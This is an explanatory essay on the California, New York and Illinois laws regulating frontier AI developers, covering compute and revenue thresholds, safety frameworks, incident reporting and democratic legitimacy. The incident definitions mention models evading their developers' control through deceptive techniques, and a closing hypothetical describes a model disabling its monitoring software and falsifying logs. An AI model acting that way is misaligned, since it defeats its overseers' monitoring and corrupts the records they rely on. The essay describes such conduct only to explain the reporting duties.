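# State Regulation of Frontier AI Developers and Its Democratic Legitimacy

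## Frontier AI and the powers of an American state

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that places safety duties on the companies training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The laws address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Congress has passed no comparable statute. The companies sell the same models throughout the country, so one state's law can change how a company handles a model used in Ohio or Texas, where nobody voted for the legislators who passed it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state has the power to do this. There is also disagreement about whether such a law has any democratic authority over people outside the state.

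### How developers train and serve a frontier model

The three laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer starts with nearly random weights, runs text and other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this across trillions of words. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions and carries out tasks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also counts the computing for those rounds toward the threshold.

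A chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand such chips running at full speed would need about 39 days. Few companies can pay for that. The law firm Akerman estimated that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

After training a model, the developer copies its weights to data centers, and each user's request runs through one of the copies. Users in Chicago and Boise therefore get answers from the same model. The developer can vary the service somewhat by state, for instance by showing a notice to users in one state or refusing to serve them, but it cannot sensibly train a separate model for Illinois. Many of the decisions that bear on catastrophic risk also come before any customer uses the model, such as which dangerous abilities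 to test for, how to guard the weights against theft, and whether to put a new model to work inside the company. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard. A developer that runs its models in those states and everywhere else has little reason to keep two sets of safety practices.

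Most of these developers have their headquarters in California. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive south. Access to money and skilled people explains much of the clustering. More than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine-learning startups in 2024 went to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The same celebratory press release puts 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies in the state, along with 15.7 percent of American AI job postings, the largest share of any state. These figures cover AI companies in general, of which frontier developers are a small part. California legislates largely for companies that employ their senior staff and make their decisions in the state, even where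 their data centers are in other states, while New York and Illinois legislate mostly for companies with headquarters elsewhere.

### Who may make the rules

Every state has a general authority, known as the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people. Building codes, quarantine rules, medical licenses and speed limits all rest on it. States hold this power without a grant from the federal Constitution. The Tenth Amendment confirms that the states or the people keep whatever powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor forbids to the states. A state legislature therefore doesn't need a clause authorizing it to regulate AI developers, but it must not do anything that the federal Constitution or its own constitution prohibits. Preventing mass deaths is one of the main purposes of the police power, so the serious legal objections to the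 frontier laws concern those prohibitions.

Congress, unlike a state, must trace each statute to a power listed in the Constitution. For AI the obvious one is the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". A company that sells access to a model over the internet to customers in all fifty states is engaged in interstate commerce on any reading of the phrase, and few lawyers would doubt that Congress could enact a frontier safety law. So far it has mostly studied the subject. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a primer from a centrist policy group, describes nine Senate forums with outside experts and a House task force whose December 2024 report made 66 findings and 85 recommendations. Neither effort led to a comprehensive statute. At the start of December 2026, one federal bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, was still being rewritten, according to *November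 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January.

The two powers overlap, so a state and Congress may both regulate the same company for the same conduct. Valid federal law can displace, or preempt, state law because the Constitution makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt a state rule expressly, or by implication where its statute conflicts with the rule or leaves no room for one. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order; Center Forward notes that only an act of Congress or a court decision can set a state statute aside. Courts have also read the Commerce Clause to forbid states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

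Within a state, the legislature writes the law, the governor signs or vetoes it, and the attorney general usually takes violators to court. A governor can also shape the text, because a credible threat of veto gives them bargaining power. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses on June 12, 2025, but reached Governor Kathy Hochul's desk only in December. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the hard negotiation that followed and quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed on condition that the legislature pass a second bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, to make the changes they had agreed. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one frontier bill, asked a group of academics for a report, and signed a different bill a year later that drew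 on their recommendations.

Enforcement differs a little from state to state. In California, the attorney general's office seeks the penalties, while the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. The Illinois Act lets only the attorney general sue for its main penalties and gives day-to-day administration to the state's emergency management agency. New York has created an office, known as DIGIT, to oversee the large developers and has opened an online portal where they must register by January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. The Illinois Act also makes regulating frontier models an exclusive function of the state, so cities such as Chicago may not add their own rules, just as the developers would like Congress to prevent states from adding theirs.

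### The laws in order of date

- September 2024: Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, an earlier safety bill for developers of the largest models, objecting among other things that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.
- June 12, 2025: the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote this bill too.
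- December 19, 2025: Hochul signed the RAISE Act, subject to the agreed changes, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that day.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 took effect.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signed the chapter amendment that gave the RAISE Act its final text. It is chapter 96 of New York's laws of 2026, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026).
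- June 26, 2026: the Illinois legislature sent SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, to Governor JB Pritzker. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, by the count in MeriTalk SLG, a news service on state and local government.
- July 6, 2026: Pritzker signed SB 315 in Chicago.
- January 1, 2027: the RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect.
- January 1, 2028: the Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor begin.

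*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gives 2028 as the year the Illinois law takes effect, but the Act sets its effective date in 2027 and postpones only some of the duties.

The three texts have also become more similar. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that Hochul's changes brought the New York law closer to California's. The Illinois sponsors worked from both. All three texts require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They differ in their deadlines and in how far an outsider checks the developer's claims.

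### Regulating development and regulating use

State legislatures have passed many other AI laws, most of which regulate particular uses of AI rather than frontier developers. California requires companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, and it has widened the right to sue over deepfake pornography. Texas has made it a crime to create and distribute intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. In October 2026 New York enacted a law, in force from June 2027, that restricts emotionally manipulative chatbot replies to minors. Colorado's first AI law, enacted in 2024, required reasonable care to avoid discriminatory results from systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The state repealed it before it took effect and enacted a narrower replacement.

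These laws regulate uses of AI. The duty arises when someone deploys a system in a particular setting, and the person protected is usually identifiable and in the state, such as a job applicant in Denver or a teenager in Buffalo. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written for employers, also contrasts the RAISE Act's concern with catastrophe with the concern about bias and discrimination in most state AI laws.

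The frontier laws regulate development. In Illinois, a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the computing threshold. Neither that definition nor the sections on safety frameworks and incident reports mention location. Only the requirement to file an annual disclosure statement with the state includes the words "in whole or in part in this State". A company could therefore, in principle, owe Illinois an incident report about a model that it trained in another state and had not yet released to anyone. The chatbot and deepfake laws do not regulate activity so far removed from users, which is why the frontier laws raise the question of state power most sharply.

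The two kinds of law overlap somewhat. The frontier laws also require developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Colorado's 2024 law applied to the developers of high-risk systems as well as the businesses using them, although a system counted as high-risk only because of the decisions it fed into. One company can fall under both kinds of law. OpenAI is subject to California's frontier law for how it manages the risks of the model behind ChatGPT, and to chatbot laws for what ChatGPT tells a lonely fifteen-year-old. An argument that a state may regulate what a chatbot says to users does not by itself show that the state may regulate how the underlying model is trained.

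### Power, legitimacy and policy

People often confuse three questions about state laws on frontier AI: whether the state has the legal power to impose the duties, whether the law is democratically legitimate, and whether it is good policy. This confusion is common in complaints about a "patchwork" of differing state rules on the same company. A lawyer may mean that the rules burden interstate commerce more than the Constitution allows. A voter in Ohio may mean that another state's legislature is governing her. A compliance officer may mean only that three sets of forms cost more than one.

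Courts decide whether a state has the legal power to pass such a law, based on constitutional text and precedent. The law firm Akerman, writing shortly before Pritzker signed SB 315, judged that the law "appears to be on solid footing". But even a unanimous Supreme Court ruling in the state's favor would not answer the Ohio voter's complaint, because a state can use a constitutional power in a way that is unfair to outsiders.

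Democratic legitimacy is a law's claim to rightful authority, on the ground that the people it binds or affects had a fair share in making it and can change it. The Illinois vote is good evidence that the state's own representatives wanted the law, but it is no evidence of what the rest of the country wants. Dougherty reports that the three states hold roughly 20 percent of the national population and, by lawmakers' own estimate, roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. Supporters cite the market share to explain why the laws will work as a national standard. That success would be awkward for the laws' democratic legitimacy, because states with only about a fifth of the population would be setting rules for the whole country.

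Whether a law is good policy depends on whether its duties reduce the risk without imposing too great a burden, and on whether another arrangement would work better. Someone can support the duties but prefer a different arrangement. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, told an interviewer that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal law would be best, but he went ahead because Congress had not acted. The trade group TechNet opposed the bill's audit requirement, arguing that there were no national standards for AI safety auditors yet. That objection would apply equally to the same requirement in a federal law.

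## Which developers and models the laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. They define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and anyone who trains or starts training one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner. All revenue counts, so Google's advertising sales alone would be enough to make its AI laboratory a large frontier developer.

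The wording differs in a few places. The table compares California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), with New York's amended RAISE Act, from the State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315, from the General Assembly.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use computing power above the threshold | Same as California | Trains or begins to train a frontier model with computing power above the threshold; no mention of intent |
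| "Person" | Not defined in the chapter | Individuals and nongovernmental organizations | Same as New York |
| Link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state | None stated, except for the disclosure statement |
| Academic exemption | None | Academic research on AI models at New York colleges; Empire AI | None |
| Access that does not count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |

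The reference to intent matters while a model is still in training. All three laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a partly trained model may not have reached that figure. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a training run that it plans to take past the threshold. The Illinois law also covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, which suggests the same result, but a developer there could more easily argue that its duties begin only when the run passes the threshold.

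New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions that the state helps to fund. Columbia could train an enormous model for research without having to comply with the law, but it would probably lose the exemption if it sold access to the model. Stanford is not exempt in New York or California. In Illinois, a state university might fall outside the law because the definition of "person" covers only nongovernmental organizations, but a private university such as Northwestern could not make that argument. Few universities could pay to train a model that large, so academics may benefit more from a small difference in Illinois's definition of deployment, which lets a developer give outside researchers access to an unreleased model without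 first publishing a transparency report.

### The link to the state

New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. According to a compliance guide in the National Law Review, the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law applies. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a San Francisco company that sells access to a customer in Buffalo deploys its model partly in New York. A company with a research team in Manhattan may also develop its model partly in the state.

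Almost any model on sale nationally will meet this test, so the clause matters more for unreleased models. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, New York's law does not apply to that model until the company releases it or starts using it in New York. The main duties in the California and Illinois laws have no such limit. MultiState suggested that New York's narrower scope might help the state against legal challenges. The vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California whose models met its other tests, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

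### Calculating the computing power

Developers can estimate the computing needed for ordinary training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

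Take a model with one trillion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe a particular product.

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is above the line. A second model, with 49 billion active parameters and the same training data, is far below it:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24

The second figure is about one-seventeenth of the threshold. The developer of the smaller model would have to train it on roughly 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

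The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Many models use only some of their parameters at a time, so a model advertised as having a trillion parameters might have only 49 billion active ones. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to whether the laws cover it.

Later training also counts. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it to favor the successful ones. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computing, which the formula does not measure well. The statutes count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the attempts. They do not specifically address abandoned runs, small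 experiments or the computing used to generate training data.

Adding the stages together makes it harder to classify companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The modified model is arguably a frontier model, since the original run counts toward its total. But the start-up still isn't a frontier developer in California or New York, because the definition requires that the "person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing. The Illinois definition probably leads to the same result, but less clearly. SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

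### Testing the definitions

A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. If better methods let a developer match last year's leading model with a tenth of the computing power, the new model could be just as dangerous but fall outside the definition. A developer that counts as a frontier developer because of a larger model need not publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold. California and Illinois encourage but do not require such developers to report serious incidents involving these smaller models.

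Distillation can produce such a model. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. If the teacher is the trillion-parameter model above and it generates all 20 trillion tokens of the student's training data, generating them takes 4 × 10^25 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. Training the 49-billion-parameter student adds 5.9 × 10^24, for a total of about 4.6 × 10^25, less than half the threshold. The student would exceed the threshold only if the teacher's own training also counted. None of the laws clearly requires that, since they count the original training run and later modifications to a preceding model, and the student is usually a new model with its own training run. The company that trained the teacher would still be a frontier developer, but a rival that distilled the model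 through ordinary paid access might not be.

The laws are clearer, on paper, about foreign open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a Chinese company trains a model above the threshold and publishes its weights, it makes the model available to New Yorkers and so deploys it partly in New York. It owes the same duties as an American developer, though collecting a penalty from it would be harder. A hospital in Albany that downloads and runs the model has not trained one, so it is not a frontier developer. The drafting is a little careless, because New York and Illinois both provide penalties for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure on file, and neither law defines that term. But only large frontier developers have to file, so the hospital should not face a penalty.

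A company can qualify as a frontier developer by training a model it never releases, because the definition depends on training rather than release. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state. The transparency report is due only when a company deploys a model.

A company with revenue of $500 million or less is still a frontier developer if it trains a model above the threshold. These smaller developers must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They don't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an outside auditor. Akerman described everyone below the revenue line as exempt from the Illinois law, which is not quite right given these duties. The test uses the previous year's revenue, which doesn't include money from investors. A new laboratory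 could therefore raise several billion dollars, train one of the most powerful models in the world and still face only the lighter requirements until the January after its sales pass $500 million.

### Whether size and revenue track danger

Governor Gavin Newsom made the best-known objection to a size threshold when he vetoed California's SB 1047, though he later signed a law that uses one. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom presented a choice between regulating models by the cost and computing needed to develop them and evaluating their actual risks. He objected that the bill might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models "may emerge equally or even more dangerous", in a passage quoted by The Hill. He also objected that it ignored whether a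 system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that he thought the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

According to Legal Dive, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially without action by Congress.

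One of the two complaints in his message is that the bill would have covered too little, because small models can also be dangerous. This is correct, and it applies equally to the laws now in force. A specialized model for designing proteins might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would probably fall outside all three laws even if its training took 10^27 operations, since it isn't designed for general output. Still, the danger from small models is a reason to regulate more of them, and it doesn't seem to justify leaving large ones unregulated.

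The other complaint is that the bill would have covered too much and burdened harmless uses of large models. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the alternative was to let companies develop unsafe systems and then restrict how people use them, with no way to enforce the restrictions. This is a good reply for catastrophic risks, because a thief who steals a model's weights will not obey a rule about high-risk settings, and a model can escape its developer's control before it has any customers. The reply is weaker for harms such as biased hiring, where an employer uses a system in a known setting and a regulator can inspect the results.

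A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but relies mainly on disclosure. SB 1047 would have required safety testing before release and a means of shutting models down, and would have made developers liable for severe harm. An overbroad definition burdens companies less when they mainly have to publish documents. Newsom's worry about false security remains, because the public could still assume that a model outside the law is safe.

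Critics can also object to the revenue line because it exempts small companies from the heavier duties even when their models are as dangerous as those of OpenAI or Google. The main civil penalties in all three laws also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores even its lighter duties faces little threat of a fine. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the version of the act that Hochul signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by what they spent on computing, and later amendments substituted the $500 million revenue line. The change favors a company that spends heavily on training but has little revenue. California's legislature recognized part of this problem when it found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then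 need further legislation.

Supporters answer both objections by pointing out that the thresholds are easy to apply. A company can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, and it already knows its revenue. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would track the risk better, but a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing. Developers and the state would also argue about the results.

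The thresholds also spare start-ups, which is largely why the states regulate smaller companies more lightly. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Senator Wiener defended SB 1047 on similar grounds, noting that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one. For now, the computing threshold alone spares most start-ups. A company that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations is not a start-up in the ordinary sense, so the revenue threshold mainly helps well-funded newcomers. It will help more ordinary start-ups as chips improve and the same run gets cheaper. SB 1047 dealt with falling prices differently. It required a model to exceed both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost, so it would not have covered a cheaper model, however much computing that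 model used.

### Who can change the thresholds

Any fixed number will go out of date, and only the legislatures can change the numbers in these laws. Each state has told an agency to advise its legislature on changes.

California has the most detailed arrangement for updating its definitions. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state body reset the computing threshold from 2027. The early version described in the California State Assembly analysis gave that power to a new Frontier Model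 Division, while the version Newsom vetoed gave it to the existing Government Operations Agency.

In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report, starting in 2028, that includes any changes it recommends to the law. The office can also make rules, and it may consider requiring further reports and publications from developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this rulemaking authority broad. The office could probably issue a rule on how to count the computing used for reinforcement learning, but a rule that changed the 10^26 threshold would contradict the statute.

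Under SB 315, the Illinois emergency management agency must report every year from 2029, in consultation with the attorney general, and may recommend changes to the Act. Its first report is due two years after California's. An earlier Illinois bill, *SB3312*, would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions specifically, but SB 315 doesn't include that duty.

A state that changed its threshold on its own would also lose some of the uniformity that developers like. Utah's failed HB 286 and the federal FRONTIER Act both use the number 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

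### What outsiders can know about training

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish how much computing it used to train a model. The transparency report must list the languages a model supports but need not give the size of its training run. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois cover ownership, addresses and contact details. The compliance guide in the National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which would presumably stay internal.

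Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, and its developer may have disclosed the number of training tokens, but researchers often have to guess both for a closed model. Suppose an outsider's best guess is 5 × 10^25 operations, but the parameter and token counts could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true total could then be anywhere from about 1.3 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the outsider cannot tell whether the model is above the threshold.

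Published accounts of the laws disagree about whether any current foundation model meets the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* asserted that none did and placed the threshold several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Akerman's estimate of perhaps a dozen covered companies implies that some models do meet it. Brookings is almost certainly wrong. The illustrative model with 49 billion active parameters is already within a factor of seventeen of the threshold, and 30,000 chips of the kind described earlier could cross it in about 100 days even at 40 percent of their full speed.

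State officials have much the same problem at first. An Illinois auditor may see a developer's internal records, but only a company that already considers itself a large frontier developer will hire one. The public should learn a little more in 2027, when large developers have to file their disclosure statements and New York and Illinois have to publish lists of those that have filed. A company's name on either list will indicate that it considers itself above both thresholds, but not which of its models crossed the computing threshold.

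## What the laws require developers to do

A safety law can impose four kinds of duty on a developer: to disclose information to the public, to report information to the state, to submit to an outside audit, and to refrain from training or releasing a model that is too dangerous. California, New York and Illinois all require disclosure and reporting, but only Illinois requires an audit. None of them forbids a developer to train or release a model because it is dangerous.

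Two earlier texts restricted release. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have barred a company from using or releasing a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying models that posed much the same risk. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons or by a model acting criminally on its own. Both texts would still have let a company train and test such a model. Hochul's chapter amendment removed the New York ban, but the ban may have taken effect first. The original act was due to start ninety days after she signed it, and she signed the amendment about a week after that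 start date.

SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed them until 2030 to give what a California State Assembly analysis called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law had no audit requirement. Advocates also pushed unsuccessfully for audits in New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

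Registration is the closest the current laws come to a ban. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. It can meet these conditions however dangerous its model is. The kind of duty a state imposes also affects the legal objections the state will face. A duty to publish invites a free-speech challenge, for example, while a ban on release would interfere much more directly with sales in other states.

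### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the three laws define almost identically. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

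- gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

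These conditions exclude some serious harms. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a payments network, choosing each target and approving each step, and does $2 billion in damage. The attack probably falls outside the definition because a human supervised the model throughout. If a model's bad medical advice contributed to hundreds of separate deaths over a year, those deaths would also fall outside it.

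A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to the state. The three laws list the same four:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

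Developers must report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. A catastrophe can be reportable for property damage alone if the damage exceeds $1 billion, and deception by a model is reportable even if it harms nobody. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not owe the states an incident report until someone was harmed, even though the theft would be one of the worst security failures possible.

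New York's original act was much broader on this point. Its "safety incidents" included theft or escape of the weights, unauthorized use of a model and the critical failure of a company's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The stolen weights would very likely have met that test. California uses a slightly wider definition in its whistleblower chapter, where weight theft counts if it leads to any property damage and the model need not be a frontier model. That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't expand the duty to report.

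### The duties in the three states

The table is based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and SB 315 as the Illinois General Assembly passed it. DIGIT is the New York office that oversees large developers.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Recipient | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | California: since January 1, 2026. New York: from January 1, 2027. Illinois: from January 1, 2028. All: review yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website | The framework, minus permitted redactions |
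| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, on the developer's website | The report, minus permitted redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: DIGIT. Illinois: emergency management agency | Nothing |
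| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: DIGIT. Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymized, combined information in yearly state reports |
| Warning of imminent danger | All frontier developers | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No publication required |
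| Registration | Large frontier developers, in New York and Illinois | January 1, 2027, with renewal every two years in New York and every year in Illinois | New York: DIGIT. Illinois: emergency management agency | A list of developers that have filed |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers, in California and Illinois; large ones also run an anonymous internal channel | Continuous | Attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues; in Illinois, also the emergency management agency | California: anonymized, combined information. Illinois: nothing |
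| Independent audit | Large frontier developers, in Illinois | Yearly from January 1, 2028; publication within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | A summary and a redacted report |

Illinois's requirements take effect on different dates. Davis Wright Tremaine lists registration and whistleblower protection among the duties that begin in 2027, and the Act sets no later date for transparency or incident reports either. A large developer that releases a model in mid-2027 must therefore summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois won't yet require it to have one. The company should already have a framework because of California's law.

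### Writing a framework and following it

The laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects. The developer must describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions it takes based on its assessments, and how it reviews those assessments and precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights, its response to critical safety incidents, and how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Finally, the framework must cover the internal governance that ensures the developer follows it, the use of national and international standards and industry best practices, and the process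 for updating the framework.

California and Illinois require the document to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, which gives the state a little more ground to object to a vague document. But none of the laws specifies the thresholds or the precautions.

A large developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, so its voluntary promises become legal obligations. Suppose a company promises in its framework to allow two weeks of outside testing for biological-weapons abilities before every release. If it releases a model after three days of testing, it breaks California's law even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that never promised outside testing can lawfully skip it, as long as it explains in its framework how it approaches such testing.

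The company can also change its promises without the state's permission and, apparently, without advance notice. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore lower its own standard, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. Publication would at least expose the change to journalists, competitors and legislators.

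### Information for the public and for the state

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. Much of this would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must add more useful information by summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

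Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

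Large developers send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models only to the states. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to the change. The National Law Review guide reports that New York's financial regulator, which includes DIGIT, currently expects these summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the one for January to March 2027 would be due by April 30. State officials do not receive the full assessments, and the summaries cover only assessments that the company has carried out.

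### One incident, reported to three states

In a hypothetical case, a large developer sells a model nationwide. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers find that a copy of the model working inside the company has switched off the software monitoring it and falsified the logs. Nobody was testing for this behavior, and the engineers conclude that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception makes this a critical safety incident, even though no one has been hurt.

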